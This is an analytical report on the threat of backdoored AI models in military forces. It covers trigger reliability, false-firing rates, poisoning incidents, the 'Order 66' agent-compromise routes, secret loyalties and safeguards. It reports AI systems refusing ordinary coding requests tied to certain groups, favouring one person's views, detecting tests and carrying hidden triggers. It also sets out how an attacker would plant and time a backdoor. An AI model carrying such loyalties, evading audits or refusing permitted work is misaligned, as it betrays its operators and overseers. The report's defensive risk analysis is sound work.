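Eighteen compromised agents would be valuable to a thief, but the other 982 would carry on working. Even the file path would leave about half the force unaffected. The attacker couldn't be sure of getting half, either, because the single-attempt rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs with the same amount of poison, and a real developer trains the model only once.

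Sending everyone the same message adds another risk for the attacker, because the failures cluster on certain prompts. Even the file path failed in all 32 attempts on 7.3% of prompts, and an attacker who used one message for the entire force might pick one of those. Using several versions would spread the risk but give the force more messages to find.

Hiding something is harder still, because a single unit that isn't fooled can raise the alarm. Ten drones that each take one independent look at a marked tank are like the ten frames in the roadside camera example. A marking that works 95% of the time, as the pasted pictures did, would fool all ten drones about 60% of the time. One that works 33% of the time, as the average ordinary object did, would fool all ten about once in 65,000 tries.

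These figures matter most if the drones share what they see. If each drone attacks only what it detects itself, the tank faces an average of 0.5 drones in the first case and 6.7 in the second. A force can therefore make this kind of backdoor less useful by letting its units compare observations, especially if some run a different model.

### How rare a false firing has to be

A large force makes so many decisions that even a very precise backdoor will go off by accident. Suppose it has 10,000 units, each of which makes 100 decisions a day:

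10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 decisions a day

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 false firing a day

With a false firing rate of one in a million, the attacker has about a 37% chance of getting through a day without a false firing and less than a 0.1% chance of getting through a week. For a 90% chance of getting through a year, the rate would have to be about one in 3.5 billion.

Accidental firings don't always expose a backdoor. A vision model's extra mistakes can go unnoticed among its ordinary errors, as with the roadside cameras, but an agent that sends a password file to an unknown server leaves a record that a technician can trace. The attacker therefore needs a much lower false firing rate for a conspicuous payload than for one that resembles a common mistake.

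#### The rule of three

Laboratory tests can rarely establish rates this low. If something never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n* and *n* is large, that chance is about 5%, so a rate higher than 3/*n* would have shown up at least 95% of the time.

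Hu and colleagues gave their finished agents 300 ordinary requests, and none of them produced the payload. On that evidence alone, by the rule, the false firing rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, which would mean 10,000 accidents a day in the hypothetical force. The researchers sampled each request 32 times, but repeating a request reveals less than trying a new one. Even if all 9,600 answers counted as independent, the limit would be about 0.03%, or about 300 accidents a day.

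An attacker who wanted evidence that the trigger would go off by accident less than once in a million inputs would need 3 million trials without an accident. The test inputs would also have to resemble what the force's units receive, and an outsider seldom has many such inputs.

The same rule applies to successes. In one of the *Silent Sabotage* scenarios, the backdoor worked in ten trials out of ten, but a backdoor that fails a quarter of the time would still do that in about one set of ten trials in 18. The results from the many scenarios together are therefore better evidence than the result from any one of them.

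A defender can't rule out a backdoor from a clean test result either. If testers try 3,000 ordinary inputs and see no payload, they can conclude that it probably appears on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that sort. A well-made backdoor would pass this test because none of the 3,000 inputs would contain the trigger.

The force has one advantage over the attacker because it can see how its models handle new inputs, and the attacker usually can't. Its units process a million of these inputs every day, which is a far larger test than any laboratory could run. To benefit from this, the force has to keep records of what the models received and investigate strange failures.

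#### Triggers with several parts

An attacker can make accidental activation less likely by requiring several signals at once. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, using a trigger that combined the robot's physical state, something in the camera image and a word in its instructions. In the tests, no single part or pair of parts set off the payload, so a defender who had found two of the three would still have seen normal behaviour.

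The extra secrecy makes delivery harder. On a sorting task, the full trigger worked 43% of the time when 10% of the training data was poison and 70% when 30% was. The attacker also has to get every part to every unit. If each part independently reaches 80% of units and the backdoor then works 70% of the time, the share of units affected is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.36, or 36%

Another word in the robot's instructions turned the same backdoor off, and the robot then completed its normal task in 91% to 93% of trials. An attacker could use such a word to spare an ally's units, but would have to deliver it as well as the trigger.

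### What could break the plan

**Retraining.** The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the war, and the model must still be in use when the war begins. The Pentagon took only months to change language models in 2026. Updates are a problem for the attacker even when the backdoor survives them, because the drones don't all update at once. In the hypothetical brigade, only 200 of the 600 drones with the shared model have its latest version. If the attacker waits for the other 400 to update, the first 200 may have moved on to something newer.

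**Changed sensors.** A slightly worse camera may not help the defender. When Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to their test photographs, the sunglasses and bandana still worked well as triggers, even when the damage visibly reduced the network's accuracy on photographs without a trigger. Some of the smaller objects worked less well as image quality fell. A different type of sensor is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so an orange square might not show up.

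**Isolated networks.** Cutting a network off from the internet makes it much harder for an outsider to send in text, and it defeats payloads that have to contact the attacker's server. But a drone's camera can still see a marking that serves as the trigger, and a system's clock can still reach a trigger date, so isolation protects a planning office better than a weapon in the field.

An attacker can practise on a copy of a public model or in a simulator, but robot experiments suggest that such practice overstates how well the attack will work on real machines. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models to switch to the attacker's task when they saw a certain object. In simulation, the robots completed that task in an average of 78.2% of trials. A real robot arm completed it in 46 of 80 trials, or 57.5%. The object stopped the arm from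 doing its assigned job in 72 of the 80 trials, so disrupting the arm's job was much easier than making it do the attacker's task.

*AttackVLA* (2025) also found lower success on a real arm than in simulation. Over 200 trials, one backdoor worked 20% of the time and another 50%. The robot with the second backdoor completed its normal tasks only 60% of the time, so a buyer might have rejected it.

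A captured drone would be a much better stand-in, provided its software was intact and up to date. Testing it could show whether the marking fools that version of the model, but not how many other drones run the same version.

The attacker's remaining option is to test the trigger on the force itself, for example by driving a marked lorry past a patrol drone to see whether the drone reacts. If it flies on, the marking may have worked, or the drone may have missed the lorry or been set to ignore it. Repeating the test would show whether the marking works, but it would also give the force a series of recordings in which its drones ignored lorries with the same marking.

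## Comparing the threat with incidents on record

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a military or police AI model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviewed evidence up to early August, found no complete attack of this kind on any AI agent.

A force that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would prompt the attacker to try something else and show other enemies where the force was weak. The attacker would keep quiet too, since the backdoor is only useful while the force doesn't know about it. Even after an attack, the force may not discover the backdoor, because triggered failures can look like the ordinary decline of an ageing model, as Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

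The lack of publicly known cases is strong evidence that no force has a backdoored model only if a real case would probably have come out. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that some force has one. The lack of known cases lowers that estimate to about 8% if one case in five would have become public by now, and to about 1% if nine in ten would have.

A mass failure would be hard to hide because too many soldiers on both sides would see it, so the lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has disabled a large force with a backdoor. It is poor evidence that nobody has prepared to, since a backdoor waiting for a war would probably stay hidden.

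Police forces might find it harder than militaries to keep an incident secret. A false face match that led to an arrest could come out in court, where a defence lawyer can ask how the police identified the suspect. But a suppressed match would probably stay hidden. The record is also short, since the Pentagon's GenAI.mil has existed for only a year.

### The nearest cases in AI

Each of the cases below lacks at least one feature of a planted backdoor, or lacks proof of it.

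| Case | Did someone plant it? | Did the model learn it? | Is there a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files on Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Text placed on GitHub and DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yes | Reportedly | Reportedly |
| The Pravda network's websites | Yes | Unproven | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, 2025 | Probably not | Yes | Political subjects in the prompt |
| Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions, 2025 | Probably not | Probably | Some questions about its own views |

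#### Malicious files in public libraries

Attackers already use public model libraries to reach the people who download from them. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes files on Hugging Face whose names suggested they were adapters. When Ali loaded them in a controlled test, they ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The library had flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI release that fetched code from an attacker's servers, and six more uploads with almost identical code.

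Somebody planted this code deliberately, but it was ordinary malware that ran when a person loaded or installed the files. It didn't depend on anything a model had learned. Microsoft treats such malware and poisoned weights as separate threats, and these discoveries don't indicate how many backdoored weights the same libraries contain.

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, which are what a defence supplier would download.

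#### Text planted for models to learn

A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator may have done in 2025 what the laboratory studies describe. Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. If so, one person with no access to the developer changed a major model's behaviour.

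Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming it would require retraining R1 without those repositories to see whether the weakness disappeared, and only DeepSeek could realistically do that. Turning off web search would be simpler and would at least show whether the model had learned the text or was looking it up. Pliny also made the result public, so the case doesn't show that an outsider could keep a trigger secret for years.

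The Pravda network, which is linked to Russia, works on a much larger scale. According to Hershkovitz, it has run more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about four-fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Some of the Wikipedia articles came to describe the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an internal conflict.

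It is unclear how much of this text has entered any model's weights. Hershkovitz's summary says such text may later enter training data or reach chatbots through search, but the case study says the network has already poisoned training data. Its evidence is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warning when asked about material from the network. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just read, so this doesn't show what the models learned in training.

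The Pravda network case shows that a state-linked group can put thousands of texts where developers collect data, far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. But the network spreads its claims openly to anyone who asks about the war, and nobody has reported a hidden trigger in its texts.

Hershkovitz lists the network as one of four real-world cases, none of which involved an army or a police force. Another is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. A group of them deliberately fed it racist messages, but everyone could see the result, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The other two cases are demonstrations by researchers, one by Carlini and colleagues on web datasets and one in which poisoned data changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner for three-quarters of patients.

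Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other groups aligned with states. But Hershkovitz names none of the incidents in that passage and cites mainly laboratory experiments and surveys, so an assessor shouldn't count these incidents as confirmed cases.

#### Worse code for Tibet

DeepSeek-R1 also has a flaw that looks much more like a backdoor. The security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, none of them relevant to the task, and ran each combination five times. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the programs had security flaws when the prompt didn't describe the customer, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the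 Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

Each description produced 250 programs, so about 68 programs were flawed in the Tibet result, compared with about 48 in the baseline. If the descriptions had no effect, an increase that large would occur by chance in about two of 120 comparisons. But CrowdStrike found significant results for several related political subjects, and chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

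CrowdStrike didn't have enough information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training R1 to follow them may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which may then have affected its unrelated work. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

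R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights. The refusals are more likely than the insecure code to have been trained deliberately, because Chinese rules give a developer a reason to want them.

The insecure code would make a poor weapon, because an attacker would gain only about eight extra flawed programs in every hundred and couldn't choose the flaws. Still, the public had been using R1 for ten months when CrowdStrike published its findings, and anyone who had noticed the problem earlier could have exploited it. The case also shows that a force that finds a trigger in a supplier's model can't conclude from the trigger alone that someone put it there.

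#### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering political questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

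The programmer Simon Willison got the same behaviour on the first attempt, then read the instructions that xAI gives the model. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that the instructions didn't mention Musk and told the model to look for sources from all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI's owner and looked for the owner's views when someone asked for its opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok compared the arguments on both sides.

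xAI soon gave much the same explanation and told the model not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. It also said that this wasn't the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). That suggests the tendency was in the weights, and that the new instruction only held it back.

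*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views as a reason to study secret loyalties. The description fits Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's posts. The case shows that a model can favour one person without being instructed to, but Grok displayed its searches, and users spotted them within days of its release. Grok is now available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, but it joined more than a year after this episode.

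### Older cases outside AI

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and sold many customers machines with encryption the agencies could break. Some employees and customers became suspicious, but the company stayed in business and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The full story came out in 2020. A weakness in a shared product can therefore stay secret for decades, even when many people could notice it.

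The agencies owned the supplier, so this case is better evidence about dishonest suppliers than about outsiders. Reading someone's messages leaves no visible damage, so the agencies could do it every day for years. But the first time an attacker makes weapons hold fire, the victim sees that something is wrong.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to network management software made by SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried SolarWinds' own digital signature, so checking the signature didn't reveal the tampering. A poisoned model update from a trusted supplier would pass the same check.

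The Russians then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, less than 1% of those who had installed the code. Each further break-in took work and increased the risk of discovery, and the security company FireEye eventually found the code while investigating a break-in at its own network. An outsider who wants to trigger a whole force at once can't limit the risk of discovery by choosing a few targets.

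The XZ Utils case shows how patient an attacker can be. XZ Utils is a small file-compression program that volunteers maintain and many Linux computers use. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and gained the authority to release new versions. In early 2024 that person added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key control affected machines. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

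Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He found it before the altered version had reached most of the systems businesses rely on. A model with a backdoor in its weights does the same amount of calculation as a clean one, so no delay would reveal it. Freund could also confirm his suspicion by reading the program's code, which an engineer can't do with a model's weights.

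### What states and military writers say

Military lawyers have publicly discussed poisoning other countries' AI. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should do it. One of his examples is an enemy drone that misidentifies American vehicles because someone corrupted its training data. The article appeared in Articles of War, a publication of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

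Conti thinks an engineer recruited inside the adversary's programme would offer the best chance of success but carry the highest risk. The article also suggests reaching training data through laboratories, universities and military contractors. Conti wants triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations, to protect civilians. The article warns against promising too much, because poisoned data might make a mistake more likely without guaranteeing it. Under the US law that Conti relies on, the president would have to approve the operation and notify Congress.

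Conti also warns that the United States is vulnerable to the same attack, because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. He writes that adversaries are developing such methods but describes no operation by any country. The article gives his personal views, and he was a graduate student at the Army's legal school when it appeared. An officer who knew of a secret American programme couldn't have written about it. The article is therefore evidence that people in the military take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used it.

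International law may not do much to stop states from poisoning training data. Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully poison the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might not break international law, but say they aren't recommending one. Their precedent for secret sabotage is the faulty software that the United States is said to have passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which they say led to a pipeline disaster. The pipeline story comes mainly from a former US official's memoir, and a former KGB officer has denied it.

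In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore points out that the law of armed conflict leaves another gap, because a state would normally poison data in peacetime, when that law doesn't yet apply. White also warns that military and civilian systems share data, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system could end up in a hospital's system. White expects states to keep poisoning data in peace and war but, like Conti, gives no example of a state poisoning a military model's data.

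Governments have also warned of the threat. Corn and Jensen quote the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as saying that even small changes to datasets could significantly alter how AI systems behave. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including those of Britain and Australia, listed poisoned data as one of three main risks in their guidance on protecting AI data. Israel's defence ministry and its national cyber agency support the project that produced Hershkovitz's study.

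IARPA's TrojAI programme is stronger evidence of official concern, because the US intelligence agencies spent years and money on finding backdoors in finished models. Laboratory attacks were already public, so the agencies could have had good reason to fund this work without ever having found a backdoor in use. More militaries now have systems worth attacking. Probasco, who wrote in November 2026 about corrupting data as a military strategy, notes that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. If so, Iran was relying on models whose training it didn't control, in a conflict with the country where many of the leading developers are based.

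## Estimating the odds for a whole force, and what lowers them

No such attack has been confirmed, so an assessor can't estimate the risk from how often they have happened. The assessor can instead estimate the chance that an attacker meets each of the six conditions for compromising a whole force, then multiply those chances. Each estimate must assume that the attacker has already met the earlier conditions.

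The units of a hypothetical force plan operations with agents built on one commercial language model. A foreign service wants those agents to stop working in at least half the units on the first night of an invasion, three years from now. In one case the service only posts text on the web, and in the other it has already recruited an engineer who can change the supplier's weights. The table gives a middle estimate for each condition, with a range in brackets. All the figures are invented, though informed by the experiments described earlier. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and multiply again.

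| Condition | Web text only | Insider at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Most units still share the model | 70% (50–90%) | 70% (50–90%) |
| The attacker reaches its data or weights | 5% (1–30%) | 60% (30–90%) |
| The model learns a useful payload | 20% (5–50%) | 80% (50–95%) |
| The backdoor survives later training | 20% (5–50%) | 60% (30–90%) |
| Tests miss it | 80% (60–95%) | 70% (40–90%) |
| The trigger works on the night and not before | 10% (2–30%) | 20% (5–50%) |

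web: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

insider: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028, or about 1 in 35

The insider does better on most rows because an engineer can try the payload on a copy of the model and add it near the end of training. The insider does worse on testing because an engineer's change shows up if anyone compares the file with an earlier one. Poisoned web text leaves the backdoor in every saved copy of the finished model, so comparing those copies wouldn't reveal it.

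Multiplying all the low figures together, and then all the high ones, gives a range of 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 52 for the web attack, and 1 in 2,200 to almost 1 in 3 for the insider. Those extremes are unlikely, because all six estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the ranges are too wide for anyone to rely much on the exact results.

By the middle estimates, access is the step least likely to succeed in the web attack. Going from the low end of its range to the high end raises the overall estimate thirtyfold. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray" because its outcome is uncertain.

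For the insider, the hardest part is the trigger. If the trigger were certain to work, the overall chance of success would rise from 2.8% to 14%, while certain access would raise it only to 4.7%. These figures also assume that the service has already recruited the engineer. If the chance of recruiting the engineer were one in ten, the overall chance would fall to about 0.3%, still 25 times that of the web attack.

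The odds depend on the target. If a drone's vision model were trained only on the force's own footage, an outsider would have almost no chance of poisoning it through web data. But an insider at the supplier could use a painted marking as the trigger. If that raised the trigger's chance of working to 50%, the insider's overall chance of success would be about 7%.

The odds also depend on the attacker's goal. If a spy needs to compromise only one unit and can keep trying, the sharing condition no longer applies and the trigger might have a 90% chance of working. The odds of the web attack succeeding are then about 1 in 700.

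### When the conditions depend on one another

An assessor who estimates each condition separately, from different experiments, can get the product badly wrong. Suppose half the services that might attempt this are skilled and half are not. A skilled one has a 90% chance of making the backdoor survive, a 90% chance of getting it past the tests and a 90% chance of making the trigger work. For an unskilled one, each chance is 10%. The average for each condition is 50%, so simple multiplication gives

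0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

But the same service has to meet all three conditions, and the correct figure is

(0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 = 36.5%

Skill ties the conditions together, and ignoring it makes the threat look about a third of its real size.

Dependence can also work against the attacker. Suppose a common trigger has a 90% chance of reaching the units but only a 10% chance of staying secret, and a rare trigger has the reverse. The chance of getting both reach and secrecy is then 9% with either trigger. Averaging the two types first would put reach and secrecy at 50% each and overestimate the chance of getting both at 25%. The table above therefore treats reach and secrecy as one condition.

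A force's own habits also link the conditions. If it keeps the same model for ten years, its units are more likely to still share that model when war comes, and the backdoor is more likely to still be in it. Changing suppliers every few months makes both less likely.

### Order 66

Multiplying the probabilities of one chain of conditions leaves out attackers who have another way in. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN describes three ways an attacker could reach a population of AI agents. Matsuoka names the scenario after Order 66 in the Star Wars films, in which soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders when they receive an order. The order can be public, because only soldiers with the implant will obey it.

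In every version of the scenario, six things must be true:

- the agents have a hidden rule
- the rule lasts until the attacker needs it
- something activates it
- the agents have the authority to act on it
- something worth damaging is within their reach
- the defenders fail to contain the damage and recover

The attacker also needs a way to reach many agents. On the release route, a shared model or add-on contains the rule from the start, and a broadcast message later activates it. On the memory route, the agents arrive clean, but someone writes the rule into their shared memory or settings and then broadcasts the trigger. On the worm route, one infected agent passes the rule or the trigger to others.

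The six-condition estimate above leaves out the memory route, because the attacker never touches the training data or the weights. Matsuoka cites the AgentPoison experiment, which planted bad examples in the memory or reference documents of three kinds of agent. It reports average success rates above 80% with less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned. A force can remove this kind of implant by rebuilding the memory from clean records. Replacing the model wouldn't help, and scanning the weights wouldn't find it.

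#### Closing every route

Matsuoka then works out the smallest sets of safeguards that close all three routes. There are three kinds:

- a safeguard that reliably prevents any one of the six shared conditions, such as a barrier that denies the agents authority to act
- a pair of safeguards that stop both broadcast triggers and spread between agents
- a group of three that stop tampered releases, unauthorised writes to shared memory and spread between agents

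Each set fails if the defender drops any part of it. A force that blocks broadcast triggers but lets its agents message one another freely is still exposed to a worm that spreads through those messages. If a force checks every release and isolates its agents from one another, an attacker can still compromise it by writing to the agents' shared memory.

The single safeguards seem to give a lot of protection for little effort, but they work better against some attacks than others. Matsuoka was mainly concerned with agents that delete files and backups, which an agent can't do without permission to delete. Limiting permissions can't prevent a weapon from holding fire or a planning agent from stopping work. The useful single safeguard against such failures is recovery, but a force may have only hours to recover during an invasion, whereas a company can spend a week restoring its files.

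#### Spread between agents

For the worm route, Matsuoka gives an invented example with two kinds of agent, networked and more isolated. Before defenders remove it, an infected networked agent infects on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An infected isolated agent infects on average 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones.

Neither kind could keep the infection going by itself, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But each kind also reinfects the other. If *a* and *d* are the rates within each kind, and *b* and *c* the rates between them, the infection grows when

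*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375

The number of infected agents would then grow by about 9% per generation. Matsuoka's second set of invented figures describes a fleet with isolated messages, checks on imported files and faster removal. In that fleet, each generation of infected agents is 38% the size of the one before. A force that tested headquarters agents and field agents separately could therefore pass both as safe and miss the loop between them.

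#### No figure for the whole

Matsuoka treats the conditions as true or false and refuses to multiply probabilities, because the available studies use incompatible scales and settings. The same objection applies to the table at the start of this section. Its figures are more useful for comparing two attackers, or for seeing what a safeguard changes, than for predicting how likely an attack is.

Matsuoka finds that researchers have demonstrated every part of the scenario but that no complete case is public, and warns against treating evidence for each part as evidence for the whole. In the real incident closest to the release route, in July 2025, an attacker used a misconfigured access token to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The attacker succeeded in using a trusted supplier to distribute the instruction, but Amazon found that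 the malicious code never ran because it contained a syntax error.

A state that plants a backdoor can also lose control of the trigger, even if it tries to keep it secret. Matsuoka raises this problem about triggers in general. Somebody else can steal the trigger, work it out from tests or buy it, and then use it on every copy of the model. A service that poisoned a widely used commercial model could be giving its own enemies a weapon.

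### Outsiders, insiders and sceptics

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, ranks the leaders of AI projects as a likelier source of secret loyalties than foreign adversaries. A chief executive may be able to override security rules that would stop a junior engineer. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, the executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal without anyone else knowing. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, and eventually to military systems.

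In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. They were warning about much more capable AI. Some of what they expected has since begun to happen. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading models increasingly automate the development of their successors and already support military targeting.

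Banerjee and Aarne instead think nation-states are the most likely to tamper with a model. States have money, secret software flaws to exploit and a history of sabotaging industrial systems, though the risk of being identified restrains them. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely to tamper, because insiders face prison.

The two rankings disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different threats. Forethought asks who could seize power in a country using its own AI. That person needs the army to obey, or at least enough of it to stop the rest from intervening. A foreign service gains if the army merely fails at the right moment, which takes a much simpler payload. An executive planning a coup might also want to disable units that would resist, but would still need working forces to hold the capital.

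A foreign state has the clearest motive for a triggered failure in wartime. Forethought's emphasis on insiders still applies to access. In the worked estimate, the recruited engineer was about 250 times as likely to succeed as the service that only posted text, almost entirely because the engineer was more likely to get the backdoor into the model and keep it there. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about staff who can read a developer's filters and write poisoned examples to get past them. An assessor should worry more about foreign states than about executives, but mainly about states that have someone inside.

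#### Serious but addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, because a secretly loyal model has to favour somebody in particular. Defenders can list the governments, companies and people an attacker might want the model to serve, then test it in situations where each one's interests are at stake. A model that treats one of them differently from comparable others needs investigating.

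There are probably few enough plausible beneficiaries to test a model for loyalty to each one. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors seldom exposed the loyalty even when they knew which politician the model was loyal to. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* acknowledges that models may detect when someone is testing them, and that a narrow loyalty may leave little trace inside the model.

The argument also applies poorly to ordinary backdoors. A vision model that ignores tanks marked with an orange square would ignore any country's tank with that mark, so a test for favouritism would find nothing. "Addressable" reasonably describes broad loyalties that affect many conversations, but it fits one fixed failure set off by one rare trigger much less well.

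#### The case that the threat is overstated

A sceptic has good reasons to doubt that an outsider could hold a trigger over a whole force. Laboratory attacks usually meet only a few of the conditions, and the researchers often give themselves access that an outsider would lack. Armies have many models and replace some of them within months. The attacker has to cause a large failure on one night, with little chance to rehearse. There are easier ways to hurt an army, such as jamming its radios or breaking into its servers. Matsuoka notes that malicious software packages are often more reliable than learned backdoors, because their payload is ordinary code.

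Most of this is right about an outsider working alone. At odds of 1 in 9,000, the web attack would be too unlikely to work for the service to base an invasion plan on it. It could still be worth trying as one of many cheap operations, since posting text costs little.

The sceptic's case is weaker if the attacker is an intelligence service with someone inside the supplier. That attacker can choose the version, test the payload and perhaps replace the backdoor after an update. Small models in offline equipment may also stay in service much longer than a chatbot at headquarters. A risk of a few per cent is serious if it could leave half a force without working planning tools or weapons on the first night of a war. An overstated risk can still be worth preventing, because some of the safeguards cost very little.

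### Safeguards, condition by condition

#### Records of where data came from

Data provenance means keeping records of where each piece of training data came from and which models were trained on it. It mainly lowers the attacker's chance of access. If careful sourcing cut that chance from 5% to 1% for the web attacker, the overall odds would fall from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 45,000. It would not change the odds for the engineer who changes the weights directly.

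Inspecting the training data does not reliably catch poisoning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls inspection a primary line of defence, but the poisoned conversations in that experiment looked harmful, which would make them easier to spot. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which neither the trigger nor the payload had to appear in the training data.

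A record of origin is useful even when the data look innocent. If a contractor turns out to have worked for a foreign intelligence service, the force can use the record to find and withdraw every model trained on its data. Records should also cover post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect developers check less carefully than web text. Some of that data comes from the public, so outsiders may be able to influence a model trained on users' ratings by giving a thumbs-up to slanted answers.

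#### Signed weights

Signing a model's weights makes any later change to the file detectable. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the saved copies throughout development and checking them at each stage. Forethought also recommends that developers fingerprint a model immediately after training and keep the fingerprint in several safe places.

Signing the file doesn't help if an engineer has already altered it. Developers can make that harder by dividing the work between teams and requiring a second person to approve changes. If this cut the insider's chance of access from 60% to 10%, the overall chance would drop from 2.8% to about 0.5%.

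Banerjee and Aarne considered direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data, partly because crude tampering sharply raises a model's measured error. That reason is weaker now, because Microsoft later demonstrated a change to fewer than ten neurons, and a change that small might not raise the error at all.

#### Staged updates

A force can send a new version to a tenth of its units and wait, say, three months before updating the rest. This catches ordinary faults, which tend to appear in use. It is much less likely to catch a backdoor, because one set to activate only in a war will do nothing during a peacetime trial and will then be installed in the remaining units.

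Staging updates limits the damage only if the attacker acts while units are still running different versions. Units on the previous version are then safe from a backdoor introduced in the latest one, but if the backdoor was in the base model all along, every version may contain it and staging gains the force nothing. The delay also leaves some units without security fixes. Staged updates are worth having for other reasons, but they deserve little weight in an estimate of this risk.

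They are more useful if the force tests the new version during the waiting period. It could compare the new weights with the old ones, run both versions on the same field recordings, and investigate any unexplained difference. It could also keep the old version ready, so that a unit whose model fails can switch back without a network connection.

#### Limits outside the model

A force can limit what a model's output can cause. Ordinary software that the model can't alter might block messages to unapproved addresses or prevent a weapon from firing outside a set area. These limits apply whether the model is backdoored, makes a mistake or follows an instruction in a captured document.

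Matsuoka compares two defenses tested in AgentWorm, an experiment in which one message could infect an agent and then spread to others. Warning the agents in words reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running them in an isolated environment, where they couldn't change their own settings, reduced full infection to zero. Yet none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had that protection switched on.

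Strict limits can also prevent useful work. CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee. A commander who finds that a third of tasks fail will be tempted to grant exceptions, and each exception brings back some of the risk.

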